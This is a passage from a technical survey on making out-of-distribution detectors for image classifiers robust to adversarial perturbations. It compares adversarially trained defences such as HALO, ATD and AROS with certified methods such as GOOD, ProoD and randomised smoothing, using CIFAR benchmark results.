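NECO ignores the length of the centred feature, and fDBD nearly does under collapse, so in this respect fDBD is the best available guide to how NECO might behave. fDBD accepted almost every input attacked at 8/255. An attacker can get a high NECO score by moving the feature anywhere in the ID subspace, while a high fDBD score also requires the feature to be far from the decision boundaries. NECO could therefore be easier to fool, unless the residual outside that subspace is unusually hard to remove.

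There is some evidence about nearest-neighbour distance from images that start out familiar. A nearest-neighbour detector that Borji tried, based on the angle between features, flagged none of his altered images, including those that people could no longer recognise. He hadn't yet adapted the attack to any detector. It only kept the original class's probability high, which was apparently enough to keep the features pointing towards their old neighbours.

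In Borji's tests, the Mahalanobis detector's performance also depended on the network. It caught every unadapted image on a ResNet-18 but only 43% to 50% on a small vision transformer, and the adapted attack evaded it on both networks.

Tests on larger datasets are also missing. The 2026 smoothing paper ran its attacks only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the largest ID dataset that Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked was TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The best results reported for many of the newer scores are on ImageNet itself, whose larger images give an attacker more pixel values to change.

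## Training detectors on attacked outliers

A detector trained without attacks usually fails against them. The obvious remedy is to train it to respond correctly to attacks. Training against OOD→ID attacks requires unfamiliar images to attack, but nobody knows in advance which ones the detector will encounter. Defenders therefore use substitutes, such as photographs from another collection, synthetic images or artificial feature vectors.

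### Adding an attacker to outlier exposure

Most of this work starts from outlier exposure, which involves no attacker. The network learns to classify familiar images as usual and to give flat class probabilities to a set of auxiliary outliers. If x is a familiar image with label y, x′ is an outlier and p(x) is the list of C class probabilities, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[F(x')\right], \qquad F(x') = \log C - H(x')$$

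where H is the entropy of the probabilities. The penalty F is zero when every class is equally likely, and it grows as the network settles on one class. With ten classes, a network that gives 91% to one class and 1% to each of the others has a penalty of about 1.8.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf added an attacker in 2019 with a method called ACET. Before each update, PGD alters the outliers to make the network as confident as possible, and the network learns to give flat probabilities to the altered images:

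$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} F(x'+\delta)\right]$$

(The published version replaces F with a cross-entropy that has the same minimum.)

ATOM gives the network an extra "OOD" class and rejects an image if that class's probability is high enough. It trains on the most informative outliers rather than a random sample, and attacks some of them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that both ACET and ATOM remain vulnerable to ID→OOD attacks because neither attacks familiar images in training.

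ALOE, from Chen and colleagues, attacks both kinds of image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} F(x'+\delta)\right]$$

RATIO uses the same objective but limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

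ALOE reportedly improved AUROC under attack by 58 points on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 1/255. The improvement is much smaller at larger budgets. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained ALOE for a budget of 8/255 and scored images by softmax confidence. AUROC was 53.8% when they attacked only the OOD images and 28.7% when they also attacked the in-distribution images. A variant trained on unaltered outliers reached 52.7% and 28.5%, so attacking the outliers in training made almost no difference in these tests.

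### HALO's separate terms

ALOE trains only on attacked images, so one term has to produce both good performance on clean images and resistance to attack. HALO, from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, separates these goals in the same way as TRADES, the classifier defence described earlier. For a familiar image, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+\delta)\big) - \gamma\log p_{\tilde y}(x+2\delta)$$

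and for an outlier it is

$$F(x') + \beta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\Vert\,p(x'+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The weight η sets the importance of the outlier loss.

The clean terms, $-\log p_y(x)$ and F(x′), train the network to classify familiar images correctly and give outliers flat probabilities. The robust terms, weighted by β, penalise any change in its probabilities under attack. The attacker in this objective only tries to change the output. Once the network gives flat probabilities for outliers and confident predictions for familiar images, that means raising its confidence on outliers, which is an OOD→ID attack, and lowering it on familiar images.

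The helper term, weighted by γ, is meant to limit the damage to clean performance. Adversarial training tends to push decision boundaries farther from the training images than the attack budget requires. To counter this, the helper image is placed twice as far from the original as the attacked image, x + δ, and its label $\tilde y$ is the class that an undefended network assigns to x + δ. If the attack has fooled the undefended network, this label is wrong for the original image, and the defended network learns that its prediction need not stay the same at the helper image's distance.

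### Why training against one attack does not stop the other

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a small network that classifies points in a plane to illustrate why both robust terms are needed. Each class fills a square with sides of length 3, and the outliers fill two more squares of the same size. The attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1.5.

At one height, a square of outliers ends at x = −4 and class 0 begins at x = 0, so the detector's boundary must lie between them. An attacker can move a familiar point as far left as x = −1.5 or an outlier as far right as x = −2.5. The table shows where the boundary can lie if the detector is to correctly classify all the points it trains on.

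| Points attacked in training | Possible boundary |
|---|---|
| None | −4 to 0 |
| Familiar points | −4 to −1.5 |
| Outliers | −2.5 to 0 |
| Both | −2.5 to −1.5 |

A network trained only on attacked familiar points could put the boundary at −3. No familiar point can then cross it, but an outlier at −4 has to move only 1 to be accepted. Training only on attacked outliers allows the opposite mistake. In the experiment, each network trained against one attack resisted that attack but not the other, and only the network trained against both was fully robust.

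The example shows that protection against one attack need not extend to the other, but it is easier than a real problem because a perfect boundary is possible and the test outliers come from the same squares as the training outliers.

### The 2025 comparison

Lyons Keenan and colleagues then compared seven training methods with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Where a method allowed a choice of score, they used GEN, the entropy score from the previous section. The attacks used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

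| Training | Clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.63% | 0.37% | 0.18% | 0.01% |
| ATOM | 91.39% | 3.33% | 49.76% | 0.11% |
| TRADES | 71.74% | 57.33% | 58.60% | 44.45% |
| ALOE | 73.78% | 50.80% | 53.70% | 31.93% |
| OSAD | 74.54% | 51.77% | 54.86% | 33.23% |
| ATD | 80.11% | 53.64% | 60.49% | 34.95% |
| HALO | 83.44% | 66.86% | 67.51% | 48.85% |

Outlier exposure alone gives no protection. ATOM has the highest AUROC in the table on clean images and partly resists OOD→ID attacks, but its performance collapses when the attacker alters familiar images.

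TRADES withstands OOD→ID attacks better than the toy example would suggest. It sees no outliers in training, yet it outperforms ALOE, which trains on attacked outliers. Training a network to keep its output stable around familiar images probably makes it less sensitive around other photographs too. The toy network got little or no such benefit.

HALO has the highest AUROC under every attack on five of the six OOD datasets. On the sixth, handwritten digits, ATD reaches 99.37% under OOD→ID attack and HALO reaches 89.02%. Across all six datasets, HALO averages 79.6% under OOD→ID attack and 61.8% when the attacker alters both in-distribution and OOD inputs.

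The attack appears to have been close to its limit, because tripling its steps to 120 lowered HALO's average by only 0.03 points. Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain the result. In a separate test with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, HALO's AUROC was 67.93% under PGD, but about 78% under both an attack built on ATD and a search that uses no gradients. If misleading gradients had been protecting HALO, these other attacks would probably have lowered its AUROC more than PGD did.

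### Do attacked outliers protect distance scores?

These results are for a score computed from the class probabilities. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced it with the relative Mahalanobis score on the same HALO network, the average clean AUROC fell from 91.13% to 83.23%. They suggest that robust networks may have a different internal structure from ordinary ones. This would fit Su and colleagues' finding that networks trained with TRADES don't show neural collapse, which distance scores rely on.

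The relative Mahalanobis score still had an AUROC of 74.39% under OOD→ID attack, but the attack targeted the entropy of the probabilities, not the distance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that testing this way can overestimate robustness.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues did attack the ordinary Mahalanobis score directly, on networks trained in four different ways. The table gives the AUROC when they altered only the OOD images.

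| Training | CIFAR-10 as ID data | CIFAR-100 as ID data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked ID images | 52.7% | 35.7% |
| Attacked ID images, clean outliers | 48.4% | 53.9% |
| Attacked ID images, attacked outliers (ALOE) | 47.9% | 54.3% |
| ID images with TRADES and helper terms | 58.6% | 60.3% |

Training on outliers helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, and attacking the outliers made no real difference on either. The network that did best was trained without outliers. These attacks ran for only ten steps, so stronger ones might lower every score.

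A likely reason is that the training and test attacks have different objectives. In training, the attacker raises the network's confidence, which depends only on differences between logits. In a collapsed network, these differences depend only on the part of the feature inside the ID subspace. Flat probabilities fix that part at a single point but leave the part outside the subspace unconstrained. The Mahalanobis score also counts deviations outside the subspace, so the network has not been trained against an attack that shrinks them.

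None of these studies trained a network against attacks on a Mahalanobis or residual score. The closest equivalent would replace F in the outlier term with that score, so that the attacks in training had the same goal as the attacks in the test.

### ATD's feature-generating adversary

ATD, Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own defence, trains directly on features. It starts with a classifier that already resists attacks and removes the last layer, so that h(x) is relatively hard to move. A second network, the discriminator D, takes the features and estimates the probability that an image is familiar. A third network, the generator G, turns random noise ν into invented feature vectors that try to fool the discriminator. The discriminator learns to maximise

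$$\mathbb{E}_x\log\min_\delta D(h(x+\delta)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\log\!\big(1-\max_\delta D(h(x'+\delta))\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_\nu\log\!\big(1-D(G(\nu))\big)$$

The discriminator is trained to accept attacked familiar images and to reject both attacked outliers and features made by the generator. The generator is trained to make the discriminator accept those features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues don't attack the generated features because, they argue, these already serve to fool the discriminator. They generate features rather than images because a feature vector has far fewer dimensions, which makes it easier for the generator to cover a wide range of outliers.

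Much of the defense's robustness comes from the robust classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary one, AUROC under OOD→ID attack fell from 86.2% to 14.7%, even though they still trained the discriminator against attacks. When they kept the robust classifier and trained the discriminator without attacks, AUROC was 72.0%. This fits the feature-matching argument, because the discriminator's only input is h(x), and training it better helps little if an attack can change those features freely.

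ATD's performance in the 2025 comparison was well below its original results. The table gives averages over the OOD datasets in each study.

| Detector and test | Clean | OOD→ID | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATD, original test | 94.3% | 86.2% | 69.3% |
| ATD, 2025 re-test | 88.0% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| ATD, re-test with extra ID images | 91.2% | 79.8% | 59.1% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 79.6% | 61.8% |
| HALO with extra ID images | 93.3% | 80.1% | 60.8% |

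The original classifier had trained on extra images that another model had labelled. Lyons Keenan and colleagues at first withheld these images to make the comparison fair, and restoring them recovered about half of the loss. Differences in datasets and networks may explain the rest. The 2022 test used eight OOD datasets and took its training outliers from photographs of food. The re-test used six OOD datasets, training outliers closely related to TinyImageNet, and a ResNet-18 network, or a variant of it when extra images were available.

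With the extra images, ATD and HALO perform almost equally under OOD→ID attack, and each is ahead on three of the six datasets. HALO therefore has a clear advantage over ATD only when training data is limited.

In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) independently tested ATD on the harder pair of datasets, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. When they attacked both the ID and OOD images, ATD's AUROC was 37.1%, close to the 34.95% in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' first re-test. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the attacked ID images, ATD also accepted 86.2% of the attacked OOD images.

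### Outliers that nobody has to collect

Collecting outliers is laborious, because the defender has to remove every image that shows a known class. Several defences avoid this.

RODEO generates its outliers with a CLIP-guided diffusion model, which produces images from noise. The outliers are meant to be varied but still close to the familiar images in style and content. OSAD uses no outliers. Its network learns to classify attacked ID images and to reconstruct the clean image from each attacked one. The reconstruction task is intended to make the network learn what the image shows and not just superficial patterns.

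AROS, Mirzaei and Mathis's defence, invents outliers as feature vectors, but with a simpler recipe than ATD's. The training has three stages:

1. Train a classifier on attacked ID images and remove its last layer.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and draw samples from it, keeping only those with very low probability density. These become fake OOD features near the edges of the clusters.
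3. Train a small detector to separate the real features from the fake ones.

The third-stage detector is a neural ordinary differential equation. It treats a feature vector as the starting point v(0) of a path, moves it according to dv/dt = g(v) for a fixed time, and classifies the endpoint. The training loss favors paths that settle at a stable equilibrium, so that a slightly perturbed feature vector ends up where the clean one would.

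Let A be the matrix of derivatives of g at the equilibrium, with entries $a_{ij}$. A standard theorem guarantees stability if

$$a_{ii} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |a_{ii}| > \sum_{j\ne i}|a_{ij}| \quad\text{for every } i$$

For example, a two-by-two matrix with −3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere meets both conditions. Small deviations then shrink at least as fast as $e^{-2t}$. After 5 units of time, the length that AROS uses, they are about 22,000 times smaller. (In the published loss, the term that is supposed to make the diagonal entries negative has the opposite sign, presumably because of a misprint.)

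The theorem covers only small deviations and gives no bound on their size. If an attacker pushes a feature far enough, it may enter the region where the dynamics lead to the other equilibrium, and so to the wrong answer. A final layer with orthogonal weights is meant to keep the familiar and unfamiliar equilibria far apart.

SaGD, from Li and colleagues, changes the geometry of the features and uses no outliers. One branch of the network places features on a sphere. Its loss pulls each image towards its class's direction $\mu_y$ and pushes the class directions apart. With a scaled feature u and a constant τ, the pulling part is

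$$-\log\frac{e^{\mu_y^\top u/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{\mu_c^\top u/\tau}}$$

The other branch uses hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. This leaves room to represent hierarchies, such as breeds within the group of dogs. The detector scores an image by nearest-neighbour distance.

SaGD trains on an attack called Jitter, which rescales the logits and adds random noise to the attack's objective. When Li and colleagues used PGD instead of Jitter, average AUROC on clean images fell from 95.77% to 60.31%. Because adversarial training tends to make the loss change sharply, SaGD also looks for network weights near which the loss is fairly flat.

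In one-class novelty detection, the training images have no class labels or all belong to one class. Outlier exposure can't work in its usual form, since a softmax over one class always gives a probability of 1. Béthune, Novello and colleagues instead train a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to estimate the signed distance from the boundary of the familiar class. Others have trained autoencoders, which compress and rebuild their input, on attacked images.

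### Did the attacks target the complete score?

AROS has by far the best reported results. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, its AUROC falls only from 88.2% to 80.1% when the attacker alters both ID and OOD inputs with a budget of 8/255. HALO falls from 83.44% to 48.85% on the same pair. AROS still reaches 74.4% on a ResNet-18, the type of network HALO uses, so network size doesn't explain the gap.

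Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the complete score, running PGD through the whole system for 1,000 steps from ten random starting points. They also adapted AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes a gradient-free search, and an adaptive version of it lowered AUROC to 76.4%. Most defences in this area have been evaluated less thoroughly.

There is still reason to doubt the result. The table shows what happened when they changed one component at a time.

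| Version of AROS | Clean | Both sides attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| Random noise as fake features | 85.3% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| Classifier trained without attacks | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| No stability loss | 81.4% | 17.6% |

The full system and the version without the stability loss use the same attack-trained classifier, so an attacker can move the features equally far in both. Nearly all the robustness comes from a small detector trained only on unperturbed features. The system does better than chance even with a classifier trained without attacks, whose features should be easy to move. ATD's AUROC fell to 2.9% with such a classifier, although on different OOD datasets.

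Training with the stability loss may have produced a much better boundary between the two kinds of feature, but gradient masking could also account for part of the result. Dynamics that shrink a perturbation by a factor of 22,000 shrink the gradient by the same factor. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so it can still work with small gradients unless rounding errors overwhelm them. A search without gradients also gets little information from a score that barely changes from one image to the next.

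A feature-matching attack would test AROS directly. AROS computes its score entirely from the classifier's features, so an attacker could ignore the differential equation and move an OOD image's features towards those of an accepted image. If the features came close enough, AROS would accept the OOD image too, however stable its dynamics. Mirzaei and Mathis describe no attack that does this, so 80.1% is best read as an upper estimate.

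The evidence for SaGD is much weaker. Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 94.83% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, including attacked and clean images, but they used attacks from a standard toolbox and, as noted earlier, describe none built against SaGD's own score. Three of their results suggest that the attacks missed the detectors:

- With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, PGD raised SaGD's AUROC from 87.26% to 88.13%. An effective attack on the score can't help the detector, because the attacker always has the option of changing nothing.
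- An undefended Mahalanobis detector kept an AUROC of 73.58% under PGD. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked both sides with the same budget, theirs fell to 0%.
- ATOM kept 72.56% under PGD, compared with an average of about 0.5% when Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked both sides.

SaGD may still be more robust than an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector because it trains on attacked images, but these tests can't show by how much. An attack that pulled OOD features towards a stored training feature would be simple to run and much more informative.

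### Can training outliers stand in for future ones?

All these defences except OSAD and SaGD assume that a detector which rejects its training outliers will also reject new ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that training on collected outliers works only when the outliers closely resemble the real OOD data, which they usually don't.

Mirzaei and Mathis use a one-dimensional example to explain why the distance between the familiar data and the training outliers matters more under attack. Suppose familiar features lie between 0 and 9, real OOD features start at 11, and an attacker can move any feature by 1. The only threshold that separates the two groups under every attack is 10. If the training outliers also start at 11, training against attacks forces the threshold to 10. If they start at 15, any threshold from 10 to 14 correctly separates the attacked training data. A detector with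 a threshold of 14 accepts every real OOD feature between 11 and 14 without an attack, and those up to 15 with one.

Without an attacker, any threshold between 9 and 11 works perfectly, so the detector doesn't have to place it as precisely. The problem is even harder in many dimensions, because the training outliers have to surround the familiar features on every side.

RODEO's results show how much robustness can vary with the type of OOD image. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Mirzaei and Mathis measured these AUROCs when they attacked both the ID and OOD images.

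| OOD data | RODEO | AROS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 37.8% | 80.1% |
| SVHN | 38.2% | 86.4% |
| Places (photographs of scenes) | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 85.1% | 82.4% |

RODEO does well on scenes but worse than chance on CIFAR-100 and house numbers. An average over many datasets hides this weakness, and an attacker who can choose the starting image would avoid scenes. AROS's results vary much less across datasets, as one would hope given that its fake features surround every cluster, but the doubts about its evaluation apply to these results too.

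Some of the comparison figures in the same study may also be wrong. The results for ALOE and ATD on two scene datasets are identical whether CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 is the ID data, which is probably a copying error.

Another limitation, shared with all adversarial training, is that attacked outliers cover only the kind of change used to make them. A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel may gain little robustness to a rotation or a large coloured patch.

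### The cost on clean images

Training against attacks makes detectors worse at detecting unattacked OOD inputs. Averaged over the six OOD datasets in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' comparison, clean AUROC is 96.6% for plain outlier exposure, 91.1% for HALO and 76.5% for ALOE. One reason is that adversarial training lowers classification accuracy, and detectors built on less accurate classifiers tend to perform worse.

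Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. AUROC for a mixture of clean and attacked OOD images is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the images. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, outlier exposure scores 90.63% on clean images and 0.18% on attacked ones, while HALO scores 83.44% and 67.51%. Outlier exposure therefore has the higher overall AUROC only if less than about 10% of the OOD images are attacked.

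That calculation weights every accepted OOD image equally. A single successful attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes, which would favour HALO even when attacks are rare. But using HALO for a wildlife camera with no adversaries would reduce accuracy without any benefit.

Lowering HALO's weight β improves AUROC on clean inputs but weakens the detector when both familiar images and outliers are attacked. Using a separate β for each lets the defender prioritise defence against one type of attack, but the effect is small. The best setting for OOD→ID attacks raised average AUROC from 80.14% to 80.73%.

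Harder datasets are a bigger problem than the choice of weights. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, no method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested had an AUROC above 50% when they attacked both ID and OOD inputs. When HALO used softmax confidence to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 67.77% on clean images and 43.09% under OOD→ID attack, which is worse than chance. The larger number of classes doesn't fully explain the drop, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues leave its cause open.

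## Smoothing and provable guarantees

The results for trained defences all come from attacks that failed or only partly succeeded, and a better attack might still succeed. A provable guarantee, or certificate, is a mathematical proof that no change to an image within a stated limit can raise its familiarity score above a stated value, whatever method the attacker uses.

### What an attack and a proof each establish

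Nobody can compute the highest score that an attacker could reach from a given OOD image, but an attack gives a lower bound on it and a certificate gives an upper bound. If PGD raises the score from 1 to 3 and a certificate caps it at 6, the true maximum lies between 3 and 6. An ID image with a score of 5 then ranks above the OOD image under the attack but not under the certificate, and nobody knows which ranking is right. A certificate with a cap of 4 would prove that the attacker can't raise the OOD image's score above the ID image's.

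Repeating this for every pair of images gives an attacked AUROC, which is an upper limit on the true worst-case AUROC, and a guaranteed AUROC, which is a lower limit. A detector without a certificate has a guaranteed AUROC of 0% only because nothing has been proved about its worst case.

The two limits can be far apart when gradient masking makes an attack fail. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) describe how this happens in detectors trained on outliers. Such training makes the network's confidence flat around an unfamiliar image. If every unit in some layer is switched off there, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD never leaves its starting point, even if a slightly different image would get a high score.

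In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) started their attacks from several points, including a lower-contrast version of the image, and added a gradient-free search. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, ACET, a defence that trains on attacked outliers, had an AUROC of 4.6%. A year earlier, Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured 88.0% on the same pair with the same perturbation budget. The two tests used different networks and training outliers, and ACET's training gives inconsistent results, so the better attacks may explain only part of the difference.

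### Interval bounds

GOOD, from Bitterwolf and colleagues, gets its certificates from interval bound propagation. The method replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. If a layer has weights W and biases b, and its inputs lie between $\underline z$ and $\overline z$, its outputs can't exceed

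$$\sigma\left(W_+\overline z + W_-\underline z + b\right)$$

where σ is the activation function, $W_+$ contains the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones. The lower limit swaps $\overline z$ and $\underline z$. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

These ranges are always valid but often too wide, because the method doesn't account for different units depending on the same pixels. If two units both compute 2a − b, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6. The excess width builds up from layer to layer, so the bounds become useless in deep networks that weren't trained to keep them narrow.

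GOOD includes the bounds in its training. It uses the same kind of auxiliary outliers as outlier exposure, but minimises an upper bound on the network's confidence over the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball around each outlier. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10, the resulting certificate guarantees that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) can raise the network's confidence in any class above 22.7%. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence in the top class is 10%.

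The guarantees can be useful at a realistic budget when familiar and unfamiliar images are easy to tell apart, at least for one pair of datasets. With SVHN as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the guaranteed AUROC was 98.1% at a budget of 0.03 (almost 8/255). The network classified SVHN's house numbers with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.5% after ordinary training.

Results were much weaker with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, even though the budget was only 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The full method guaranteed an AUROC of 54.2%, but its AUROC on clean images was 70.0%, below the 84.3% of an ordinary network. Some of the training outliers showed CIFAR-10 classes, and the network could satisfy the bounds on those only by becoming less confident about familiar images too. When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the bounds only to the easiest 80% of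 outliers in each batch, clean AUROC rose to 85.6%, but the guaranteed AUROC fell to 42.3%.

GOOD also needs a fairly shallow network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 90%, the same as an ordinary network of that design but below the 95% that a ResNet-18 reaches.

### A certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

ProoD, from Meinke and colleagues, avoids this loss of accuracy by separating the two tasks. A small network of five convolutional layers, the discriminator, estimates the probability d(x) that an image is familiar. It trains with interval bounds on the outliers. A standard deep classifier estimates the class probabilities $p_c(x)$ on the assumption that the image is familiar. The final probability for class c is

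$$d(x)\,p_c(x) + \frac{1-d(x)}{C}$$

so an image that the discriminator regards as unfamiliar gets nearly equal probabilities for all C classes, whatever the classifier's output. Since $p_c(x)$ can't exceed 1, the detector's confidence anywhere within the budget is at most

$$\frac{C-1}{C}\,\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} d(x+\delta) + \frac1C$$

Only d needs a certificate. With ten classes, if the interval bounds show that d can't exceed 0.3 around an image, the confidence can't exceed 0.37. This limit holds even if the attacker completely controls the classifier.

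The discriminator is a poor detector on its own and assigns low values of d to many familiar images. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ to its output before the final sigmoid. On CIFAR-10, Δ is 3, which multiplies the estimated odds that an image is familiar by about 20. The shift improves detection on clean images but weakens the guarantee. In the example, the limit on d rises from 0.3 to 0.90 and the limit on confidence from 0.37 to 0.91.

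The table gives their results with CIFAR-10 as ID data, SVHN as OOD data and a budget of 0.01. Only the OOD images were attacked.

| Method | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.63% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | 87.39% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
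| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD barely reduces performance on clean images. Its attacked and guaranteed AUROCs are less than a point apart, so the attack was nearly as strong as any attack could be, which no test can establish without a certificate. For GOOD, the true worst-case AUROC could be anywhere between 43.4% and 76.8%.

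The guaranteed AUROC of 53.3% is barely better than chance. With high-resolution photographs of animals as the ID data, ProoD guaranteed between 57.5% and 67.4% against flowers, aircraft and cars. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it guaranteed about 20%, which is higher than the near-zero AUROC of an undefended network under attack but far worse than chance.

AUROC also hides how weak the guarantees are at the threshold a detector uses in practice. To guarantee that a detector rejects an attacked image, the certificate has to cap the detector's confidence below that threshold. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method, including their own, can give useful bounds on the false positive rate. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, later computed ProoD's guaranteed FPR95 on CIFAR-10 as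 100%. This means that, at the usual threshold, the proof doesn't rule out an attack that gets every OOD image accepted.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that certified detectors could not yet compete with adversarial training at a perturbation size of 8/255. This compares proven guarantees with measured results, so the certified figure will usually look worse even if the detectors are equally robust.

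### Certificates from random noise

Interval bounds require a network trained for them. Randomised smoothing works with any network because it certifies the average behaviour over many noisy copies of the image, instead of the network's output on the image itself. It measures changes to the image by their Euclidean length.

The simplest version uses a majority vote. The detector adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, accepts or rejects each copy, and follows the majority. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would be rejected, and p is above one half, the vote remains "reject" for every change shorter than

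$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, this radius is 0.47. On a CIFAR-10 image, that covers a change of about two brightness levels in every pixel value.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, certified four detectors this way, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. One of them, PostNet, estimates how densely the training data surround an image's features, so it is closely related to the feature-distance scores. After training with noisy images and with σ = 0.2, it certifiably rejected 92.9% of OOD images, at an average radius of 0.48. But it certifiably accepted only 51.8% of ID images, and it wrongly rejected almost all the rest, also certifiably.

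This kind of certificate guarantees that the decision won't change, but the decision can still be wrong. At σ = 0.5, a PostNet trained without noise had certificates for all OOD images, with an average radius of 1.37, equivalent to about six brightness levels per pixel value. But it rejected every image, so it had no certificates for correctly accepted ID images.

The majority vote would work just as well with a threshold on Mahalanobis distance, the residual or the distance to the nearest neighbours. No published work appears to have certified any of these scores by smoothing or through the Lipschitz condition described earlier.

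DISTRO, from Franco and colleagues, adds a denoiser to ProoD. The system adds Gaussian noise to each image before it reaches the main classifier, then removes the noise with one step of a diffusion model, which tends to remove part of the attacker's perturbation too. ProoD's discriminator still receives the original image, so its interval certificate remains valid. On CIFAR-10, both systems had a guaranteed AUROC of 59.5% at a budget of 0.01, averaged over the same OOD datasets. Clean AUROC stayed at 98.7% and accuracy at 95.5%.

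Under attack, AUROC rose from 64.2% to 83.2%. When both systems were retrained with the same network and outliers, it rose less, from 64.6% to 71.7%. Neither gain is provably guaranteed. The attack settings came from the ProoD tests, which involve no randomness, and Franco and colleagues note that the noise from diffusion makes standard attacks much less effective.

They also report a second guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for Euclidean changes, which sounds much better than it is. If p is the smoothed network's highest class probability, and it is above one half, their theorem caps the probability after any change shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ at

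$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.12 and p = 0.6, the radius is 0.03 and the cap is 0.80. Once p is above about 0.66, the cap exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. An image with p below one half, which is what a good detector should produce for an OOD image, gets no certificate. Franco and colleagues give such images a score of zero, the best possible result for an OOD image.

The AUROC compares the caps of ID images with the caps of OOD images. Since the cap rises with p, this mostly ranks images by p. The 89.0% therefore measures how well the smoothed confidence separates unattacked images, and it isn't a lower limit on performance under attack. A guarantee would compare the clean scores of ID images with the caps of OOD images at one fixed radius.

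### How far an attacker can move a median

Averaging works for probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but feature-geometry scores may have no upper limit. A few noisy copies with enormous scores could then shift the average by any amount. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem for systems that draw boxes around objects by using the median over the noisy copies instead of the mean.

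The bound takes only a few steps to derive. Choose any value t, and let q(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x scores t or less. An attacker who changes the image by δ, with Euclidean length ε, shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by ε. This can lower q, but only by a limited amount. The worst case is when the copies scoring t or less all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker pushes the cloud straight across it. Only the noise in that one direction then matters, and it follows an ordinary bell curve, so

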